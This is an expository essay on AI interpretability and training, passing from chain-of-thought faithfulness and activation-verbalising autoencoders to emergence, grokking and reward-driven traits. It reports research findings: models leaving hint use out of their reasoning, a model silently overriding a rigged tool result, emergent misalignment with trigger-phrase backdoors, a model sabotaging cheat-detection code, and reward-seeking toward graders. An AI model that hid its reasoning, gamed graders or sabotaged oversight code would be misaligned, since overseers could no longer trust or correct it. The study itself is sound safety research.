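The chains of thought that reasoning models write look like a much richer explanation. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about what these texts are, even as the models solve famous mathematical problems.

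The commonest test of their faithfulness starts with a question that a model answers correctly. The researchers ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, perhaps a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. *CRoS* (2026) counts the result like this, though some other studies also use hints that point to correct answers:

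acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of those cases, the rate is 25 per cent.

The best-known result comes from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested in 2025 whether models acknowledge hints that influence their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of honesty. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they learned to do so but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

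Young then ran similar tests on 12 models with published weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted a model's rate better than size did.

The rise from 25 to 89.9 per cent does not by itself show progress, because the models and the graders both differed. The choice of grader alone can change the result, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Keyword searches are crude, but the gap is large enough to suggest that someone who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint's role.

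A high score doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. A model that cited the hint every time, whether or not it had affected its answer, would score 100 per cent. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) adds that a model may process several routes to an answer at once and write out only one of them. In the Dallas example, "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would accurately describe one route that researchers traced, but omit the shortcut the model used at the same time.

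### When the model needs its working

Whether a chain of thought is faithful seems to depend partly on whether the model needs it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares simple hints, which a model can use directly, with complex ones that it has to work through. All eleven models in the study sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them, though the worst did so about ten times as often as the best. The models rarely used complex hints without mentioning them, except for Qwen3.5-122B.

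The study also corrects a flaw in earlier work. If a model can't solve a question, it may use a complex hint because it has no better way to answer. Restricting the test to questions that the models could solve unaided roughly halved the rate at which they followed complex hints.

This fits the finding that removing Claude Sonnet 4.5's strongest lens directions harmed its performance much less when it wrote out its working. Text that a model needs in this way is part of the computation, and the model cannot easily leave out a step it depends on.

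However, a model may not need much of its chain of thought. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have reached an answer, which researchers call performative reasoning. A chatbot can probably name a capital without writing out any steps, so its reasoning about Sydney would be less trustworthy than its reasoning about a long calculation.

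### Carrying the 1

The reason a chatbot gives afterwards reflects its computation even less closely. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but their tracing found no sign of carrying.

Haiku's reply is a good description of how people add. Haiku learned to write such descriptions from text by people who had learned addition at school, but it learned to add through training that adjusted its parameters until its answers were right. Ordinary training does not compare the description with the procedure the model uses. The model need not be hiding anything, so asking it to be honest may not help.

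### Turning activations into English

Some researchers have tried to get an explanation from the activations instead. In May 2026, Anthropic presented a method for doing so under the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The technical paper is more careful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the activation verbaliser, receives an activation vector *h* and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

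FVE = 1 − average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. On three Claude models, the method scored 0.6 to 0.8. The method works much like a sparse autoencoder, but uses a few sentences of English instead of a list of features.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries that another Claude model wrote, and they penalise the verbaliser for drifting far from the style of those summaries.

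The descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training examples and found prompts translated into English whose responses were still in the original language.

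In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account by showing that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the question.

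The researchers can also edit a description and see how the model's behaviour changes. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. They changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, turned both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The set-up was brittle, but adding a random vector had less effect.

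### A translator that may guess

The translator is itself a language model that nobody can fully explain. Astral Codex Ten criticises translators of this kind for making "shameless guesses" when they fail to identify what is going on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a translator might infer things that the activation does not contain. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of such false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

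Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check than claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score cannot help check claims about reasoning. They imagine a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news, or replacing it with something false, would barely change the score.

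They also argue that changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the editing experiments shows that the activation affects the answer, but not whether it is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. This reading seems right to me, and the ambiguity matters most in the cases where the method would be most useful.

In tests of Opus 4.6, descriptions suggested that the model recognised an evaluation in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being evaluated. The measure fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as it should if the descriptions are accurate. But nobody can observe the supposed belief directly, and a state that only responds to artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way.

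A cruder worry is that the verbaliser only guesses the text the model was reading and comments on it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of activations added no information beyond the input text. Later evidence is more favourable. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on twelve models that were further trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. Verbalisers that had never encountered these versions still named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that the small model Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying things like a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the writing itself.

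The descriptions therefore contain some information from inside the model, but different translators give different accounts of what is there. Another kind of translator, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an oracle's answers and an autoencoder's descriptions of the same activation shared only a minority of their concepts. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) names vagueness and invented details as important problems with the oracles.

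Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding true ones near the end of training. Rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. None of their changes made the descriptions much better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which a user would want to know. They suspect the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

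### Predicting what an edit will do

One way to find out what a model would have done is to change the prompt and run it again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that looks for odd behaviour in real conversations and investigates it this way. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigators renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so they could tell that the names had caused the error without looking inside the model.

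Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read activations help predict the results of such edits. A second model read the conversation and estimated whether an edit would change the behaviour, with or without access to sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles. None of the tools improved its predictions. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, the descriptions rarely (0.6 per cent of the time) stated that one caused the other.

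The test is strong evidence that a readable list of what is active in a model is a poor guide to why the model did something. It isn't evidence against tracing, because it excluded activation patching and other interventions.

### A rule that staff can change

Pafla and colleagues put a similar kind of experiment at the centre of what "explainable" means. In their view, a system is explainable when it gives people something they can change, with an effect they can depend on. They imagine a clinic that has to decide whether a patient with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. Staff enter 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the clinic computes:

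score = 1.0 × (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 × (raised troponin) + 0.5 × (over 65) − 1.0 × (clear cause unrelated to the heart)

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that enters the blood when heart muscle is damaged. A score of 2 or more puts the patient on the fast track. A nurse enters an abnormal ECG and an age over 65 while the troponin result is pending, and the score is 1.5. When the result comes back raised, the nurse changes that one entry and the score rises to 2.5. If a doctor asks why, the nurse can answer "ECG abnormal plus troponin elevated". This is correct, because those two entries add up to 2 without the patient's age.

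The clinic later adds a chatbot, which also recommends the fast track and gives sensible reasons. The doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result were normal. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture, but that it would still lean towards the fast track. Its reasons change when the nurse updates the record, but the staff can't tell which update caused which change in the advice.

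They could run the chatbot 30 times on each version of the record, as Karvonen and colleagues did with Gemma. That would show the effect of one edit for one patient, but the same edit might have a different effect on the next patient's record, whereas under the scoring rule its effect is always the same. Pafla and colleagues do not rule out that language models could meet their standard, and they see promise in systems that show intermediate steps users can edit.

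They also argue that an explanation sometimes has to restore a shared practice. In another of their examples, a waiting-room screen starts calling numbers out of order. An AI assistant displays "Triage override applied" and a list of medical factors, but the patients keep arguing. A clerk then announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies, and that the queue will resume at number 10. People sit down again because they know what will happen next and how to recognise an exception. The assistant's list didn't help them, though it may have been entirely accurate.

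### Explanation as communication

The sociologist Elena Esposito (2023) goes further in separating explanation from a system's inner workings. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, she follows the social theorist Niklas Luhmann, for whom communication never transfers a thought from one person to another. On this view, people explain a decision by saying something that lets the listener make sense of it, without disclosing what their neurons did. The explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond or object. Esposito thinks demanding more from machines is a double standard. A program can produce the explanation afterwards, by a different process from the one that made the decision, and can adapt it to whoever is asking.

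Esposito's standard describes ordinary conversation well, but a false explanation can meet it. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant because of a postcode, and a separate program gives low income as the reason. The applicant understands this explanation and sends payslips to dispute it. The communication has worked by Esposito's standard, even though the applicant has contested the wrong reason. The explanation would fail the standard that Pafla and colleagues propose, because correcting the income would not change the decision.

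People's own explanations can fail in the same way. Šekrst and Geld recall a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the pictures, and asked them to explain their choice. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Their reasons were much like those of people whose pictures had not been swapped. The experimenters could tell that these explanations were wrong only because they had recorded the original choice.

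The comparison supports Esposito's claim that people get by without access to one another's mental processes. It doesn't show that they should accept the same lack of access to a system that makes decisions about thousands of people, especially when investigators can rerun that system with one fact changed. Esposito concedes that a successful explanation does not guarantee that people will use the result well.

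### Explanations that make people too trusting

Experiments with users suggest that this gap is serious. Pafla and colleagues cite a series of studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, meaning that people accepted a system's output when they should have rejected it. Some participants switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading a persuasive rationale. Highlighted words can have a similar effect, because a system that gives a wrong answer may highlight the words that seem to support that answer.

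In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether an AI system's explanations help people who are about as accurate as the system. People did better with the system's help than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Pafla and colleagues also cite a positive result, from a study in which explanations helped groups better judge whether mushrooms were edible. People can check an explanation that points to something in the picture, but a fluent paragraph may only persuade them to agree.

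Even a completely faithful explanation can do harm. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. Some participants could see how the model weighed each feature. This helped them predict the model's estimates when it used only two features. But it also made them worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. Similarly, a nurse who is busy checking the arithmetic of the clinic's scoring rule might not notice that the rule does not fit an unusual patient.

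## Unplanned abilities and behaviours that appear in training

Most of what a network learns is unplanned. As Barez and colleagues put it, people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by combining a rough estimate with a table of final digits, a method that nobody at Anthropic chose, whereas somebody at the clinic decided that a raised troponin result should count for one point. People mainly notice unplanned learning when an ability arrives suddenly or a behaviour is unwelcome, and they then tend to call it emergent.

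### What "emergent" means

In 1997, the philosopher Mark Bedau defined a behaviour as weakly emergent if it follows from a system's parts and their rules but can only be worked out by running the system. The usual illustration is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. One starting pattern of five squares keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The rules determine that number, but people found it by running the steps.

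A system's behaviour would be strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the system's parts, even with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power. David Chalmers has argued that consciousness is the one clear case. The text a language model writes isn't strongly emergent, because a computer derives it from the model's parameters every time the model runs.

Surprise depends on the observer. Someone who has watched the five-square pattern a dozen times is no longer surprised by it, but still has no shortcut through its 1,103 steps. A typing error in a program can surprise everyone without being emergent, because anyone who reads the faulty line can see what it will do.

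In art and cybernetics, "emergent" has often meant something closer to "unexplained". *Creating black boxes* (2011), a paper for a symposium on electronic art, notes that cybernetics, chaos theory and artificial life all studied systems with important features that remained unexplained, which people came to call emergent. It compares an artist's experiments with emergence to building a black box on purpose, and criticises artists for using the term too loosely. On this usage, a behaviour stops being emergent as soon as somebody explains it. That may suit an artist, but a company that calls its chatbot's behaviour emergent in this sense is saying only that it doesn't understand the behaviour.

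AI researchers also use the term "emergent" loosely. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination, in-context learning, scaling laws and sudden "aha moments" as emergent phenomena that smaller models lack. In-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its parameters, is a reasonable candidate. But small models also hallucinate, and a scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to models of many sizes, including small ones.

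Bedau's definition is the most useful one for training, because it turns emergence into a question about shortcuts. Some shortcuts exist. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described how it had predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Nobody had a comparable method for most of the individual things the model would be able to do. (The definition also covers larger arrangements, such as a feed together with its users, but training alone supplies plenty of cases.)

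### Ten tokens in a row

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability of a language model as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and collected dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes, but the version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better. On a broad exam of school and professional subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models of 70 billion or more did much better. The results worried people who wanted to predict what the next model would do, because the scores of smaller models gave no sign of the coming improvement.

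Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way the tests were scored. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-token answer only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
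|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

The model's per-token accuracy improves a great deal between the first row and the second, but its score rises by only 11 points. Between the last two rows, per-token accuracy rises by 9 points and the score rises by more than 50. Small tests make the early progress even harder to see. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, the model has about a 91 per cent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test.

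Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, the models improved smoothly with size. When they used larger tests, they found that the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules: an exact match with the right answer, and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the right option ranks first. They then produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

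Wei's group had anticipated part of this. They warned in their paper that exact-match scoring could make gradual progress look like a sudden jump, and showed that loss on several tasks was improving while the scores were still flat.

The objection explains where many of the jumps came from, but the jumps still matter. A telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, and so is a program that fails to run because of one wrong symbol. If people need the whole answer, all-or-nothing scoring measures what they care about, and a model's usefulness can change quickly while its per-token accuracy rises slowly. Per-token accuracy is therefore worth tracking as an early warning.

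### What survived the objection

In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes and found that size hardly affected performance when models had the same loss. On some tests, including one of school mathematics, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then rose, even when they used continuous measures. A smaller model could therefore reach that level if it trained for longer, which counts against the idea that only models above a certain size can have these abilities.

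Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict even when a model learns gradually. A model that assigns a 30 per cent probability to the right option and 35 per cent to a wrong one scores nothing on that question. If the figures become 34 and 33, it scores full marks. To forecast the score, a researcher also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2024 that forecasts lose much of their accuracy at this step.

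Chance also affects whether a network learns a task. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many small networks that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data. On some tasks, networks of the same size split into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A company that trains one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump in performance even though the chance of success rises steadily. The gap between individual networks that learned the task and those that did not is real, and changing the metric would not remove it.

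All of this evidence comes only from the network's scores. To find out whether the network's internals change suddenly, researchers have to examine them during training.

### Copying from earlier in the text

The clearest case in language models is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied in 2022. Each attention layer contains several heads, which select earlier tokens by different criteria and copy information from them. An induction head continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "Petra Lindqvist" has appeared and "Petra" appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Lindqvist" next, even if the name was never in the training data.

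This takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, one head adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Lindqvist" records that it followed "Petra". When "Petra" appears again, the induction head in the later layer uses this information to find "Lindqvist" and raise its score.

Olsson and colleagues saved copies of their models throughout training and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. A model that uses the preceding text well should predict later tokens better. Early in training, the difference was under 0.15. Within a short window it rose to about 0.4, which corresponds to giving the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had a visible bump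 there.

Two things can change at the same time without being related, so the team tested the link by altering the architecture. One-layer models, which normally can't form induction heads, showed no sudden improvement. When the researchers let each head combine information about a token with information about the one before it, one layer was enough to form them, and these models improved suddenly too. In small models, switching off the induction heads removed most of the in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, and those models probably also learn from their prompts in more complex ways.

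The suddenness plausibly arises because the two heads depend on each other. The first is of little use for this job until the second exists, and the second needs the first's output to work, so training only weakly favours the formation of either. Once both exist in rough form, improving one makes it more useful to improve the other.

A model's overall loss can fall smoothly even if many individual abilities improve in sudden jumps. Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that networks learn very many small skills, each fairly abruptly and at a different time. With 10,000 such skills, the average would look like a smooth curve. This would explain why OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss accurately but forecast its abilities poorly.

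### Addition on a clock face

In a 2022 paper, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described training small networks on part of an arithmetic table and testing them on the rest. In one case, the network learned the training examples almost perfectly after about a thousand steps but needed close to a million to get the others right. For most of that time, it looked as if it had memorised the examples and would never learn the rest. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation grokking.

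In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained one instance by examining the internal workings of a network that had learned to add modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 30 is 130, which wraps round to 17. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

As Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, recounts, the network had turned addition into rotation about a circle. It represents each number *a* as an angle *wa*, by means of cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. It then combines the two inputs in the way a school trigonometry formula prescribes:

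cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score that depends on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 when *c* is right and lower when it is wrong. With *k* = 1, an answer off by one scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network Nanda and colleagues analysed used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

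Once they knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it had formed at each point in training. They kept only the five frequencies in the network's output and computed the loss. They also removed only those frequencies and checked how well the network still did on its training examples.

The network memorised its examples in roughly the first 1,400 steps, and its performance on new pairs stayed poor for about the next 8,000. During that second period, however, the loss from the five frequencies alone was falling, and the network relied increasingly on them, even for pairs it had memorised. Performance on new pairs visibly improved when training removed the memorised answers. The training procedure shrank every parameter slightly at each step, which favoured a compact method over large sets of stored answers once that method was available.

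The scoring objection doesn't apply here, because the loss on new pairs is a continuous measure and it also fell late and steeply. Only a measure based on the mechanism showed the progress. Nanda and colleagues could construct that measure only after they had analysed the finished network, so it could not have served as a warning the first time.

Park also concludes that people decoded the network only because they already knew enough mathematics to recognise the pattern. This solution may not generalise, since Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that similar networks sometimes learn modular addition by another procedure. Language models also see most of their training text only a few times, so they have less opportunity to train for a million steps on examples they have memorised.

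### Six thousand pieces of bad code

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an unwelcome change that they had not been looking for. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with a program and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples contained anything about ethics, politics or AI.

The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked it about other things, it sometimes said that AI should enslave people, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. Another model graded the replies. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, about 6 per cent were. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

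Two comparisons narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, so programming as a subject was not the cause. Neither did a model fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. Only the apparent reason for writing the flawed code differed. The researchers could also hide the effect. When the training examples had flaws only if a certain phrase was present, the model gave bad answers only to prompts that contained the phrase, so someone who tested it without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

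Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues soon obtained cleaner results by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and 99 per cent of answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in models with only half a billion parameters. It was therefore not limited to code, GPT-4o or very large models.

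### A character in the activations

The most popular explanation is that such training changes which character the model plays. A language model learns from text by all sorts of people, so it can continue text as a helpful expert or a villain would. Insecure code written for no legitimate reason is weak evidence that the writer is malicious.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the model starts with 99 per cent of its weight on a helpful writer and 1 per cent on a malicious one, and that they write insecure code 1 per cent and 50 per cent of the time. After one insecure reply, Bayes's rule gives the malicious writer a weight of

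0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

If the user asked for the flaw for a class, the helpful writer would supply it just as readily, so the weight stays at 1 per cent. Training by small numerical adjustments doesn't follow Bayes's rule exactly, but Betley and colleagues found the same pattern.

In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad data. One feature that became more active after fine-tuning responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's activations made such answers rarer. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough to reverse most of the misalignment.

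Soligo, Turner and colleagues reached a compatible result without an autoencoder. They took the average difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers and removed that direction. This reduced misalignment even in models trained on different bad advice.

These interventions are good evidence that the direction has a causal role, but they don't show whether "persona" is the right name for it, or why training produced a broad change when the examples required only a narrow one. Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated the second question by penalising any change outside medicine. With the penalty, they trained a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere, so a narrow solution exists. The broad solution was more robust when the researchers disturbed it. It also fitted the examples with smaller changes to the parameters, which seems to be why training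 finds it.

Good behaviour can also spread beyond what was trained. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts, to train beneficial traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in subjects outside the training, and they kept the improvement under adversarial pressure. This suggests that bad behaviour spreads widely because of how these models learn in general, not because malicious behaviour spreads especially easily.

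### What reward selects

Fine-tuning on examples shows a model what to write. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score may not depend on how the model reached its result, so the model can learn more behaviours that nobody planned.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for correct final answers. During training, the model began to write much longer reasoning, in which it sometimes broke off to remark that it had noticed something before reconsidering earlier steps. DeepSeek called one such passage an "aha moment". Zichen Liu and colleagues soon found similar passages in the output of the model DeepSeek had started with, so reinforcement learning had probably made an existing behaviour more common rather than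 created a new one.

Learning to cheat can similarly lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real tasks that allowed such cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. When asked to work on code meant to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. As with the security class, the effect depended on what the act appeared to mean. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model went on cheating.

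The basic pressure is easy to write down. Suppose a share *p* of a model's attempts show some trait, that these earn an average reward of *R*₁, and that the others earn *R*₀. If one adjustable number *x* controls the share through *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), a training step of size η changes the share by about

Δ*p* ≈ η *p*²(1 − *p*)²(*R*₁ − *R*₀)

In reinforcement learning, a trait spreads if it occurs alongside higher reward, whether or not it causes that reward. It also spreads much faster if it is already common. With the same advantage in reward, a trait present in half of the attempts spreads about 640 times as fast as one present in 1 per cent, and a trait that never occurs can't spread at all. Real training methods rescale rewards and adjust billions of numbers together, so the 640 is only illustrative. But a toy model by the research group Geodesic also produces this "rich-get-richer" pattern,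 and the group uses it to argue that a model's properties before reinforcement learning deserve more attention.

### Wanting the grade

Many researchers worry about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that. A model can also earn high rewards without this reasoning. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good action for every training task. The two kinds of model would look the same in training but might behave very differently afterwards, when the grader is absent or easy to fool.

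In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues try to make such arguments quantitative. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and test it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. Earlier debates relied mostly on verbal arguments, so people who disagreed about whether training would favour scheming had little they could measure together.

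One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. A simple example shows why this might happen. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 10,000 training attempts. If it divides them evenly among 10 kinds of task, the model can practise a trick that works on only one kind in 1,000 attempts. If it divides them among 1,000 kinds, the model can practise that trick in only 10. In both cases, the model can practise a strategy that works on every kind in all 10,000 attempts, as long as what it learns on one task carries over to the others.

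Careful reading, arithmetic and checking one's work are also useful in nearly every task, so variety favours them too. Varied training could therefore produce either a generally competent model or one that reasons about its grader, depending on which strategy was more common at the start, which earns more reward, and how well each carries over to other tasks. All three have to be measured for the model in question.

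The direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo and OpenAI used invented documents to teach versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from successive stages of reinforcement learning, that their grader preferred one thing and their users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Both results may be right, since Olmo 3 is a different model and was trained differently. If they are, reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seekers, and researchers still need to find out how the two training runs differed.

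### What selection leaves open

In one respect, reinforcement learning may be less emergent than it looks. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments with eight language models and seven training algorithms, in which a single pattern of parameter change accounted for more than 99 per cent of the gain in reasoning performance and grew in nearly a straight line. By extrapolating from early training, the researchers could skip much of the rest, making training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping over 96 per cent of the performance. This is a shortcut in Bedau's sense. It predicts how well the model will reason, but the experiments did not examine the model's traits.

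The traits a model acquires in training can depend on chance. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had the small model Qwen3.5-2B grade its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the grades as rewards. All sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts, mostly questions about the model itself, in the same order. Half used one wording of the request for a grade and half used another. The resulting models differed widely. Some claimed human-like feelings, one became a Party loyalist, and another produced incoherent strings of hyphenated words. Before this training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but the trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

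It is a toy project, and a model that grades itself has no fixed target, so the results of ordinary training should vary less. Some of the claims about feelings also mean little, because many of the models had come to answer "yes" to almost any question. But nobody can predict from the average pressure on a trait which of several outcomes a single run will reach, and a company usually releases the result of one run.

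Researchers also need to name and measure a trait before they can explain how common it becomes. Reward-seeking is on their lists because they had already debated it for years. Before 2025, few people would have thought to test whether a model trained on insecure code would produce text in favour of enslaving humanity.

The rewards also do not determine what a learned trait will lead a system to do outside training. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the researchers could not have told from the reward which one the agent had learned.

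## How feeds and their users change each other

A platform keeps training its feed ranker after release. Users respond to some of the posts the ranker selects for them, and the platform trains the next version on those responses.

This is a feedback loop, and it can produce a feed that neither the designers nor the users wanted.

### A user with no preference

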